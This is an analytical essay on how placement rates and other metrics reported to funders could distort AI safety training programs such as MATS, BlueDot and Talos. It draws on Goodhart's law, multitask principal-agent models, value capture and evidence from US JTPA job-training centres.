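# How metrics reported to funders can distort AI safety training programs

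## What AI safety training programs do and what they report

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Most researchers enter the field through a few dozen programs that teach newcomers, match them with mentors and introduce them to employers. These field-building programs are courses, bootcamps, fellowships and student groups that aim to bring people into AI safety work or prepare them for it.

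The larger programs charge participants nothing, and several pay them. Donors cover the cost and want to know what their money achieved. The programs mostly report how many people they trained, how many of those people now work in the field, and how many papers resulted.

### The kinds of program

Introductory courses take in the most people. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses of 25 to 40 hours, which people take in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Most start with a general course on where AI is heading and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. BlueDot reports more than 10,000 alumni.

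Student groups do a similar job on campus. Pathfinder, a program of the nonprofit Kairos, funds the organisers of university AI safety groups and pairs them with more experienced organisers. Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100.

Bootcamps pack their teaching into days or weeks of full-time attendance. ML4Good runs them in person in several countries. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a more technical bootcamp for people who want to learn the machine-learning engineering that safety research teams use.

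The next stage is a part-time research project. SPAR, also part of Kairos, matches aspiring researchers with experts who supervise them remotely. In autumn 2025 Kairos listed 309 mentees on 80 projects in 55 countries. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people.

Full-time research fellowships are the most selective and expensive kind of program. MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, brings fellows to Berkeley or London for 12 weeks. Each fellow works with a mentor from a nonprofit or a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and receives $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and a computing budget. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 got offers, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's data.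 LASR Labs runs a 13-week program in London in which teams of three or four fellows must each write and submit a paper. The Talos Fellowship, the European policy equivalent, consists of eight weeks of guided reading, a week in Brussels and, for the strongest fellows, a paid six-month post at a think tank or public body.

People usually move through these programs roughly in order, from a course or student group to a bootcamp, a part-time project and then a full-time fellowship, and having followed this route is now a credential in itself. Many people skip steps, though. LASR's past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and chemistry and physics PhDs who had never worked on AI safety. Those who take every step can be counted more than once, because if someone goes through BlueDot, SPAR and MATS and then joins a safety team, all three programs can report that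 person as a success.

### Who pays

A few philanthropic funders pay for nearly all of these programs. The main one is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mostly directs money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. When Coefficient Giving began working on AI risk, the field was so small that it mainly funded "talent pipelines and early-stage research centers", according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025). Its first grant to what became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the program was some students' side project. In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years.

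Its standing call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, names BlueDot's courses, MATS and ML4Good's bootcamps among the projects it has funded. ARENA got about $1 million in January 2025, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. The call refers to all such work as "capacity-building", which it explains partly as "increasing the number of careers devoted to these problems". So the number of people who took jobs in the field is fairly close to what this funder meant to fund, even if those careers are a means to something else.

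The other funders give much less in this area. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and most of its grants go to reducing risk from AI, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the funding platform Manifund. The fund gave roughly $34 million to 89 organisations across several causes in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). By comparison, Coefficient Giving now gives $25 million a year to Kairos alone. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced a grant of $129,000 to the Talos Fellowship, about a twentieth of the €2.5 million that Talos planned to spend that year.

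Most of Talos Network's budget has historically come from Coefficient Giving. In a public appeal, Talos described this as a problem because some European governments and think tanks hesitate to take on staff whose salary comes entirely from one American donor, and it asked other donors for €200,000. Few programs describe their dependence so plainly, but any program with one dominant funder has a strong interest in what that funder looks at.

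### Why the programs report proxies

Donors ultimately want a lower risk of catastrophe from AI, but nobody can observe that in time to decide on a grant. If a catastrophe never happens, nobody will be able to tell from that which researcher or bootcamp helped, and one fellow's contribution would probably be too small to detect even in hindsight. Research quality is also slow to judge. LASR Labs tells applicants that learning to see which projects are promising "often takes many years", while a grant runs for one or two.

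People also disagree about which work helps at all, so they can agree on how many alumni found jobs and still disagree about whether that number is good news. One reader commenting on the announcement of the $50 million grant asked how Kairos would ensure that the people it trains do not end up helping AI companies move faster. Someone who runs a university group replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome, and that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would still be good on balance because so few people work on safety. The reader was not persuaded, and asked whether adding one of each would slow AI progress down or speed it up if capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers nine to one.

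Funders and programs therefore work with proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. These are the common ones:

- Headcount is the number of people who applied to a program, took part in it or completed it. Those are three different numbers, and for SPAR's latest round the first is about twelve times the second. Throughput is the number of people a program completes in a given time.
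- A placement is an alumnus taking a job, grant or further position that the program counts as AI safety work. The placement rate divides placements by the alumni counted, who may be all alumni or only those who answered a survey.
- Publications are papers by participants, often with citation totals. MATS reports more than 215 of them, over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each. When it was recruiting for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS gave 115 papers, 5,200 citations and an h-index of 32.
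- Organisations founded are new nonprofits and companies that alumni start. MATS counts more than 30 initiatives of all kinds. In the program's 2024 survey, which the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* describes, one answer was that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS.

These numbers appeal to grantmakers with many applications to review, mainly because each is available within months or a few years and an outsider can compare them across programs without judging anyone's research.

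### The headline figures

Programs report their placement rate more prominently than any other number. These figures were current in the programs' own material in late 2026, except that Talos's count stops at 2025.

| Program | Share of alumni | What counts as success | Alumni counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 75% | now working in AI alignment, transparency and security | everyone who finished before 2026; no number |
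| BlueDot Impact | 25% | an "impactful role" within six months of completing a course | "our graduates"; no number |
| LASR Labs | 90% | having "gone on to work in AI safety/security" | previous cohorts; no number |
| Talos Network | 70% | having moved into a role that contributes directly to AI policy and safety | 83 people, 2022 to 2025, of whom 58 succeeded |

MATS used to report that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, a figure that still circulates. It now reports 75% of those who graduated before 2026. The drop could reflect older alumni leaving the field, or a lower rate among 2025 graduates, who have had less time to find a job. For example, if the 80% still holds for the older alumni and 2025 graduates make up a third of the new total, 65% of the 2025 graduates would be in the field (two thirds of 80 plus one third of 65 is 75). MATS does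 not give the size of either group alongside the percentage, and its total of 631 alumni includes people who finished in 2026.

It also doesn't say there how it found out where people work. If it used a survey, the rate is probably too high. MATS's alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses, when the program had trained more than 450 people, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond.

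BlueDot's 25% is the hardest to interpret. A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, and BlueDot estimates that only a few thousand people are "working to make AI go well". Most likely, either "impactful roles" includes many roles outside AI safety (BlueDot also teaches biosecurity), or the 25% describes a smaller group, such as recent graduates or survey respondents. It is also possible that BlueDot alumni make up a large part of the field. Without a definition of "impactful roles" and a denominator, readers can't tell which explanation is right.

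LASR repeated its 90% figure in the call for its winter 2027 cohort, again without giving the number of alumni. With small cohorts, a few people either way would noticeably change the percentage.

Talos is the only one of the four to give both the numerator and the denominator. However, the same appeal mentions an alumni network of more than 100 people, so the 83 may leave out some of them, perhaps the most recent. Talos also does not explain how it counts a fellow whose only relevant role was a six-month post that Talos paid for. It calls those posts "placements" too, though funding a post is different from an employer deciding to hire someone.

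Ranking the programs by this table would be a mistake because they count different things. MATS counts only people who are in the field now, while LASR and Talos count anyone who entered it at some point, including those who later left. BlueDot counts outcomes only up to six months. Its participants also spend at most 40 hours on the course, while MATS fellows spend 12 weeks in the program after a very selective admissions process. If BlueDot's definition of relevant work were strict, a quarter of the people in an introductory course finding such work might be a more impressive result than MATS's.

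Kairos reports that around 80 past participants now hold full-time jobs in AI safety, but it doesn't report a percentage. It had an AI agent search for these people, then checked each one by hand against what it calls a relatively high bar. SPAR alone had supported more than 800 people by late 2025, so a percentage would look poor next to LASR's, though that would not reflect badly on a program that takes students early and part-time.

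These figures all show where people ended up, but not how many would have got there anyway. An audit of 17 programs found this gap across the field. A commenter on Talos's appeal also asked whether its fellows do more to reduce the risk from AI than the people who would otherwise have been hired. A placement rate can't settle that question, whether it is 70% or 100%.

### How many people this involves

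*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of what the field has published about hiring, counts about 20 research fellowships and projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from them in 2026. The projection includes part-time programs such as SPAR, which must account for a good share of the total. Still, that is a very large number for a field of a few thousand people. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Żurek guesses that there are 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships, with graduates in the mid-hundreds each year, and that these overlap with the research programs.

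Much less is known about what happens to these people afterwards. Żurek cites the old MATS figure and a compilation of alumni records from several other fellowships, both near 80%. Żurek is wary of relying on either, since MATS is unusually prestigious and the compiler of the records listed reasons to doubt them. Żurek thinks the true share across all late-stage fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower, particularly for short or remote programs.

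A program whose next grant depends on placements and headcounts may start to choose its candidates, cohort sizes and teaching to raise those numbers. The numbers could then keep rising while the resulting research becomes less valuable to the field.

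## How a reported number can change a program

The worry about reported numbers comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. A program's funding depends on a number it reports, such as its placement rate.
2. The program can raise that number by changing its design: whom it admits, how many people it takes, what it teaches.
3. Some of those changes lower the long-run value of the research that its alumni produce.
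4. Nothing else holds the program back from making them.

If all four are true, the program will report a better number but do less good than it would have with the same money and nothing to report. This comparison leaves out any benefits of reporting, such as warning a funder that a program is failing, so reporting could still be worthwhile overall even if the argument is sound.

To show that funding depends on the number, critics would need evidence that grant decisions followed it when programs were otherwise similar, or grantmakers who say that it decided a grant. Showing that funders ask for placement rates isn't enough, because a grantmaker can ask for them and then decide on other grounds. But programs may change their behaviour if they believe the number affects funding, even if they are wrong about their funder.

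The claim that programs can raise the number is the easiest to support. A fellowship that stops admitting people without machine-learning experience will very probably place more of its fellows, and comparing experienced with inexperienced fellows in the same program would show roughly how many more. The claim about long-run value is much harder to support because it partly concerns people who never took part. Evaluators would need to know what the rejected candidates would have contributed if admitted, perhaps ten years later, and whether they found equally good training elsewhere.

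The last premise is too strong as worded, since every program has some restraints. The question is whether they are strong enough. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by a member of the MATS team, wrote that the market eventually corrects an ordinary startup, while AI safety nonprofits get their feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. If so, the restraints are weak, and companies and prestige may even push programs toward the same hires as the placement rate does. The essay itself argues that research grantmakers and second-stage programs like ARENA and MATS can keep their standards high even if outreach attracts many weak candidates. That would limit the damage from an introductory course that lets in too many people. It would do less about a late-stage fellowship that teaches the wrong things, because after that only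 employers and grantmakers are left to notice.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The better-known version, which came later, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programs, made a broader claim. He held that when officials use a number to make decisions, people will corrupt the number, and the number will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first harm can occur without the second. A police department that fails to record complaints makes its figures wrong, but it may police the city as well as before. In another of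 Campbell's examples, police made both their figures wrong and the justice system worse. They needed to show that they were solving crimes, so they arranged lighter sentences for burglars who confessed to additional burglaries, some of which the burglars probably hadn't committed.

Campbell called this evidence mostly anecdotal. In one anecdote, people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate safeguards protected the vote count and few protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and money had always depended on the votes, while hardly anything had depended on the census until recently. In another, an employment office rated staff by how many clients they placed in jobs, and staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place. Researchers later studied this pattern in US job training.

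Neither law explains why a number stops reflecting a goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which could affect a training program.

The simplest, which they call regressional, occurs even if nobody changes their behaviour. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so whoever picks the programs with the highest scores also tends to pick programs that were lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Suppose quality and luck follow bell curves with the same spread across training programs. A program whose number is two points above average will, on average, be only one point above average in quality. This happens with any imperfect measure, but it's fairly mild, because a funder who goes by the number still does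 better than one who picks at random.

In the extremal mechanism, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A fellowship might raise its placement rate from 50% to 70% by teaching better, but to get from 90% to 99% it might have to admit only people who already have job offers. Funders who had seen only rates between 50% and 70% would have no reason to expect this.

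In the causal mechanism, someone raises the measure without advancing the goal. Their example is a teacher who trains students in test-taking, which makes test scores a worse measure of what the students know. Interview coaching could do the same in a fellowship by helping more fellows get jobs without changing the quality of their research.

Finally, the adversarial mechanism involves another person with their own goals. In the standard example, the British in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant give a formula for such cases in which the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the measure that the other party rewards. Program staff who care about research but also need their next grant fit this description well, without necessarily being cynical or dishonest.

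Once a measure stops tracking its goal, pushing it further can be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and proves that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely if very large gaps are not especially rare (a "long tail"), because the highest scores may come mostly from cases where measure and goal are far apart. Interview coaching looks like the weak form, while cutting research training to make room for it looks like the strong form. But when staff hours are fixed, even useless work takes time away from other work.

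### The multitask model

Economists have a standard model of this problem. In Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a principal pays an agent who divides effort among several tasks, but can measure only some of them. In older models the agent had a single task, so a reward affected only how hard the agent worked. With several tasks, a reward also affects which tasks the agent works on. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, where opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and teach the basic skills on the test instead.

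In their starkest result, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. A job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. The contractor finds both kinds of effort equally tiring and is happy to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Any bonus for punctuality then makes the contractor put all their effort into punctuality, so the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee and ask for a sensible mix of both kinds of effort.

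Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how large a reward should be in less extreme cases. If the principal can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, and the agent does some of both, the best reward per unit of the first task is:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes as the agent does more of the measured one, and C₂₂ is how much harder it becomes as the agent does more of the unmeasured task itself. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be smaller than B₁, perhaps zero. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger.

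A fellowship could be in either position. Helping fellows apply for jobs takes time they could spend on research. But staff who talk to employers may learn which research problems need people and become better mentors. The model therefore doesn't imply that rewarding placements is always harmful.

The size of the reward matters, as a small example shows. Suppose a program divides ten units of effort between placement work, p, and research depth, d, and produces a value of 2√p + 3√d. The square roots mean that each additional unit of either kind of work adds less than the one before. Without a reward from funders, the program shifts effort until one more unit would add the same value to either kind of work, which happens when 1/√p = 1.5/√d. That gives p and d values of about 3.1 and 6.9, for a total value of about 11.4.

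Now suppose that the program also gains one unit of reward, in the form of funding, for every unit of p. It still cares about value exactly as much as before, but it now maximises value plus p, so the condition becomes 1/√p + 1 = 1.5/√d. The program chooses p = 8.7, and value falls to 9.3. Smaller rewards give the results in between:

| Reward per unit of placement work | Placement work (p) | Research depth (d) | Value |
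|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 11.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 11.4 |
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 9.3 |

With the full reward, placement work nearly triples while value falls by about a fifth. The program would have produced more value (9.5) with no placement work. But a reward of 0.1 does almost no harm, because a small shift in effort away from the best split barely changes the value. So evidence that funders give the number a little weight would not show that programs lose much value.

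The figures are invented, and two assumptions make the reward look worse than it might be. The first is that the program starts from the best split. If its staff preferred research to careers advice and spent only one unit on placement, value would start at 11.0, and a modest push toward placement would raise it. The second is that effort stays at ten units, though a program with better numbers would presumably get a bigger grant. The extra money would help less than one might expect, because at the full reward nearly all the additional effort would also go into placement. The program would need about 16.7 units to get back to a value of 11.4.

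### Three ways the loss can come about

In the example, someone at the program knowingly responds to a reward. Law schools did this after *US News & World Report* began ranking them, according to a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder that Nguyen (2024) discusses in *Value Capture*. Some schools had specialised in social activism or in serving their local community. The ranking did not count this, and schools that fell in it quickly lost donations and applicants. Most of the specialised schools gave up their missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around what the ranking did count, chiefly the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates. That employment rate is close to what AI safety programs call a placement rate. The administrators' own values may not have changed. If fellowships adjust deliberately in this way, they should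 leave evidence, such as admissions rules that changed after a funder's request, or staff who admit in private that they would choose differently if their funding were secure.

Funders can also produce the loss by choosing among programs, even if no program changes its design to raise the number. Suppose two fellowships start with equal budgets. One places 90% of its fellows in routine work, and the other places 60% but trains deeper researchers. If a funder raises the first budget by 30% a year and cuts the second by 10% a year, the first fellowship has three quarters of the money after three years. If the number of fellows is proportional to budget, the placement rate across both has risen from 75% to about 83%. Interviews with staff would reveal no distortion, because neither program has changed what it does. The evidence would be in the funder's record of which programs grew and which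 closed.

Third, staff may come to care about the number for its own sake. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. A person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit and usually simplified version of those values, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning. Nguyen returned to the subject in a 2026 book, *The Score*, and summed it up as "the simplified version takes over" in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

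Nguyen contrasts the law school administrators with their applicants. Some applicants had a practical reason to care about rankings, because employers did. But most seemed to want the highest-ranked school simply because it was the highest-ranked, and no longer asked what they wanted from a legal education. Nguyen thinks the same can happen to groups. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, and the index's committee released it with a long report on how crude it was. Governments largely ignored the report and came to care a great deal about their rank, although a high rank brought no money or other concrete reward.

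The most plausible version for training programs is what Nguyen calls application capture. People go on describing their values as they always did, but use the metric whenever they have to judge a particular case. The staff of a fellowship might sincerely say they want to reduce the risk from AI, and then judge the last cohort by how many fellows found jobs. Using a placement rate this way isn't capture if the team checks every so often whether the rate still reflects what it cares about, and drops it if not. Nguyen observes that such controlled use of a proxy often becomes capture without anyone deciding on it, as when people buy a step counter for their health and years later have forgotten about health.

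Value capture doesn't require funding to depend on the number. If a funder announced that it would ignore placement rates, a captured team would still try to raise them, while a team that had only been adjusting to please the funder should change course fairly soon. This suggests one way to tell the two apart.

### Applicants, programs and the meta trap

Programs have to meet funders' metrics, but they also set criteria that other people try to meet. Places at MATS are so scarce that applicants have a strong incentive to learn what the selection process rewards and tailor their applications to it. Critics of MATS have argued that this is already happening and that the quality of its fellows has suffered, which MATS disputes. One commenter in another online discussion suggested that such gaming gets worse when funding is scarce, because people who are repeatedly rejected may become more cynical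 and start to imitate whatever they think grantmakers want.

Applicants who game the numbers a program relies on mislead the program and can lower its value, even if its funder never looks at any statistics. Evidence of such gaming is therefore poor evidence that the program is distorting itself for funders.

Programs also measure their success by admissions to other programs. If a course counts admission to SPAR as a success, and SPAR counts admission to MATS, the course can report good results before anyone has done safety research. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others, debated this problem a decade ago under the name "meta trap". "Meta" meant work that helps others to do good, for example by recruiting them.

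*EA risks falling into a meta trap* (Hurford, 2015) describes a plan to pay someone to find volunteer mentors for new university groups, which would recruit students who would later donate to effective charities. Hurford counted five steps between the donation and any actual help. Each step is meant to multiply the effect of the money, but each can also fail. In the worst case, the movement would resemble "Club Club", a joke from Hurford's college days about a club whose only activity was recruiting members. Hurford funded plans of this kind and did not think the movement was in the trap yet.

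Shah (2016), who helped to coordinate local effective altruism groups, worried in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* that each organisation in the chain could distort its work to improve its own metric. This concerned Shah more than Club Club did, because nearly every chain does end in some direct work. A team that supports local groups might count how many of them are large. The groups might then hold big speaker events and list vaguely interested students as members. A group that counts pledges to donate might use free food and social pressure to get signatures from students who soon drop out. Shah did not believe that things had gone this far, but suspected that milder versions were real, and that pledges from local groups were worth less than the average pledge.

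Each extra step between a measure and the outcome it stands for can weaken the link between them. Suppose that success in a course correlates at 0.7 with success in a part-time project, which correlates at 0.7 with success in a fellowship, which correlates at 0.7 with the value of later research. If the errors at each step are independent, success in the course correlates with research value at only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. In practice the errors are probably not independent. If all three programs favour people with published papers, their judgements will agree much more closely than this calculation implies, and all three could misjudge the same people.

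Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours replied in *Why we need more meta* that most people running meta organisations already knew Hurford's arguments, so donors should not take the post as a reason to stop funding them. Another reader thought people are generally biased against indirect work because its effects are harder to see. Years later, a commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* suspected that the field had undervalued field-building because it took the meta trap too seriously. These replies are good reasons not to give up on recruitment and training. They are a weaker answer to Shah's concern about metrics, because staff can know about a bad incentive and still have to respond to it.

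### Telling distortion from other problems

A program can report a misleading number without having changed anything it does. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, the audit of 17 programs by an evaluation specialist, concludes that a field funding training on this scale without knowing whether it works "is not moving fast, it is moving blind". That criticism is about measurement, and the programs themselves might be excellent and might be designed exactly as their staff think best.

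Shah gives an example in which each reported number is correct but the total is wrong. Five organisations each spend $1,000 on the same person, who then does an additional $2,000 worth of good and would not have done it without all five. Each organisation can fairly report that it doubled its money, but together they spent $5,000 to produce $2,000 worth of good. The error comes from adding up the reports, and it can occur without any organisation changing its behaviour.

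The two problems are harder to tell apart when a program both runs an activity and counts it as an outcome. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 70% Talos reports includes six-month posts that Talos itself funds. If Talos funds them because they are good training, and would do so whatever it reported, the only problem is measurement error, because the figure overstates how many fellows employers chose to hire. It would be distortion if Talos had moved money from more valuable teaching into posts in order to raise the figure. The published percentage would be the same in both cases. An outsider could correct it by recounting the alumni without the subsidised posts, but would also need to find out when and why the budget changed to tell whether the program had been distorted.

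Disagreement about goals is an even harder problem, because people can disagree about whether a change is a distortion or an improvement. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic wrote that MATS had removed nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment, and had taken on many who worked on easy but useless ones. One would expect this if MATS were chasing placements. A member of the MATS team replied that the complaint was about two mentors, that both did important research, and that one of them had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. The decision drew on advice from a committee that included experts in the mentors' field, and on feedback from earlier fellows.

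This would be distortion only if MATS thought the two mentors' research was more valuable than what replaced it and dropped them anyway because of some number. The exchange contains no evidence of that. The critic accepted that the case concerned those two mentors, admitted not knowing the details, and said that most of the dispute was over things the majority of the field gets wrong. The critic also praised MATS as the best-run organisation they had come across. If MATS sincerely shares the majority's view of which research matters, it would probably have made the same choice even if its funding were guaranteed and it had no placement rate to report.

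## Earlier programs judged by placements

The closest thing to a test of how placement rates change what program staff do comes from US government job training. The rules for rewarding placements there differed between states and changed over time, and a large randomised experiment measured how much the training helped. The data from careers work in effective altruism are much weaker, but the organisations are far more like AI safety programs.

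### The rules of the Job Training Partnership Act

Congress passed the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) in 1982 and replaced it in 1998. The act funded more than 600 local centres that offered poor and unemployed people classroom courses, subsidised on-the-job training and help finding work. Centres had wide discretion over whom to admit and what to teach.

The act required the Department of Labor to judge centres by their return on investment in people's skills, which in practice meant how much training raised earnings over a working life. This was too slow and expensive to measure routinely. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) reports that one experiment at just 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The department instead used proxies, mainly the share of people who had a job on the day they formally left the program, their average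 wage, and the cost per person placed.

States paid training centres awards based on these numbers. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) compared the rules of 16 states between 1987 and 1989 and found no two alike. Indiana paid nothing unless a centre met every standard, Iowa paid for each standard met, and New Jersey ranked centres against one another. In 1987 the average award was 7% of a centre's budget, and the largest was nearly 60%. Centres had to spend at least 70% of an award on training and could spend the rest on staff pay, though there is little evidence that many did. Managers had other reasons to want awards, including their professional reputation, and local politicians often cited the awards as proof that they were fighting poverty well.

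The department tried to make the standards fair. For most measures, it started from a level that three quarters of centres had recently reached, then adjusted it for local conditions and for the people each centre enrolled. For example, if the share of welfare recipients at a centre was ten percentage points higher, its required employment rate was about 2.8 points lower. This should have made centres less tempted to turn such people away.

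Because awards depended on averages, a centre could also improve its figures by enrolling only its most promising applicants and leaving part of its budget unspent. Mississippi paid centres to spend at least 85% of their budgets, which suggests officials there took the problem seriously.

### When to count someone as finished

Centres had some choice over when someone formally left. Under the program before JTPA, some had listed people as enrolled for two or three years after last contact, which kept failures out of the figures. The department therefore required JTPA centres to close a case after 90 days without services.

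Centres had a window of 90 days in which to close each case. If someone had a job when training ended, closing the case at once was best for the centre's figures, because the person might later lose the job. If someone was unemployed, it was better to wait until they found work or the 90 days ran out.

*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) used data from the 16 centres in the experiment and found that centres timed people's exits in this way. *The Performance of Performance Standards*, a 2011 book by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, reports that this timing raised the employment rate to 58.3%, from the 47.0% it would have been if centres had counted people on the day their training ended.

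That gap alone doesn't show that anyone was gaming the rules. People find jobs in the weeks after a course, and a centre still helping them look would have good reason to keep their cases open. The centres' behaviour at the end of the year is harder to explain innocently.

Awards depended on the rate for a year ending on 30 June. A centre usually reached that date with some unemployed people who had finished training but whose cases were still open, and it could choose which year to count them in. Suppose the standard is 64%, and a centre has closed 200 cases and has ten unemployed people left:

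| People with jobs among the 200 | Best choice for the remaining ten | Rate for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (75%) | close all ten cases | 71.4%, still above the standard |
| 130 (65%) | close three and keep seven for next year | 64.0%, just above the standard |
| 110 (55%) | close all ten cases | 52.4%, but the award was already lost |

The centres in the data followed this pattern, with those far above or below their standard closing unemployed people's cases sooner at the end of the year than those near it. An unemployed person's need for help doesn't depend on whether their centre is one point or ten points above its standard, so the award is by far the most likely reason for the difference.

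A centre can pick its reporting dates and still train people just as well, so the practice by itself proves only measurement error. But Courty and Marschke also found signs of distortion in the training itself. The centres that timed exits most heavily produced smaller earnings gains. Centres were more likely to cut training short in June, and people who trained in June gained less. Courty and Marschke think managing the figures took staff time away from training.

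The comparison between centres is weak evidence for this, since there were only 16 centres and a badly run one might both game its figures and train people poorly. The shortened training in June is stronger evidence because it changed what participants received. It is probably the clearest sign in these studies that a placement target made the service worse.

### What happened when the measures changed

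Between 1988 and 1992, the department moved from counting how many people had jobs on the day they left the program to counting how many had jobs 13 weeks later. It hoped the change would lead centres to offer training with more lasting benefits.

In early 1994, Courty and Marschke surveyed managers at the centres from the experiment. Eleven answered the questions about the new measures, and nine of them said that case managers had started following people until the 13-week date. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing during those weeks. Case managers pressed employers to keep people on until the third month, and arranged counselling for anyone who lost their job. All the managers said that centres stopped contacting people after the third month.

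Some of this help was probably useful, since childcare can determine whether someone keeps a new job. Any program also has to stop helping people at some point. But it's suspicious that every centre stopped just after the measurement date, and asking an employer to wait a few weeks before firing someone does little for that person's skills. The survey doesn't show whether people would have gained more if centres had spent the money on training. It is good evidence that the measure changed what centres did, but not that the change was harmful overall.

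The department also dropped the cost measure, because it believed that rewarding cheap placements discouraged longer training. Marschke found in 2002, as Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues report in their 2011 book, that centres then offered more vocational classroom training, but that earnings gains fell because this was the least effective of the main kinds of training. It was also the most expensive, so the cost measure had discouraged centres from offering it. Officials had assumed that longer training must be better. Critics of AI safety programs could make the same mistake if they assume that whatever a metric discourages must be more valuable.

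Placement figures could also decide which organisations got money. The centre in Cook County, Illinois, paid outside providers to do much of its training. Carolyn Heinrich studied these contracts and found that providers' performance against earlier cost-per-placement standards was the most important factor in who won them. The centre also demanded much better results from its providers than the state demanded of it. Whether awarding contracts based on placement figures is harmful depends on how closely the figures track the benefits of training.

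### Short-run placements and long-run gains

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith tested this in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), using data from the experiment, in which researchers randomly gave some accepted applicants access to JTPA training and denied it to others for 18 months. The gain that training caused is the difference in later earnings between the two groups, adjusted for those who never took up their place.

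An experiment can measure the average gain from training but not each person's gain. Heckman and colleagues therefore sorted participants into 43 overlapping groups by age, race, education, welfare status, training centre and other characteristics. For each group, they estimated how much training had raised earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. They checked whether the groups that did well on the rewarded measures, such as having a job 13 weeks after leaving, were also the ones that training had helped most.

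In 20 of 32 comparisons, groups with better scores gained less. For women, this was true in 15 of 16. No measure explained more than an eighth of the variation in gains. The most encouraging result was for men, where groups with more people in work after 13 weeks had larger earnings gains over 30 months, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

One possible reason is that good training leads some people to return to education. This lowers their earnings for a year or two but raises them later, so a short-run measure counts some of the best outcomes as failures.

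Heckman and colleagues conclude that the short-run measures have "essentially a zero correlation" with long-run gains, which is a little stronger than their data support. The estimated gains are very imprecise. For example, women who had finished high school but gone no further gained an estimated $460 over 18 months, with a standard error of $470. Errors that large could hide a real relationship. Only one of the 32 results was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. It is safer to conclude that nobody could show the measures predicted long-run gains, and that they can't have predicted them very well.

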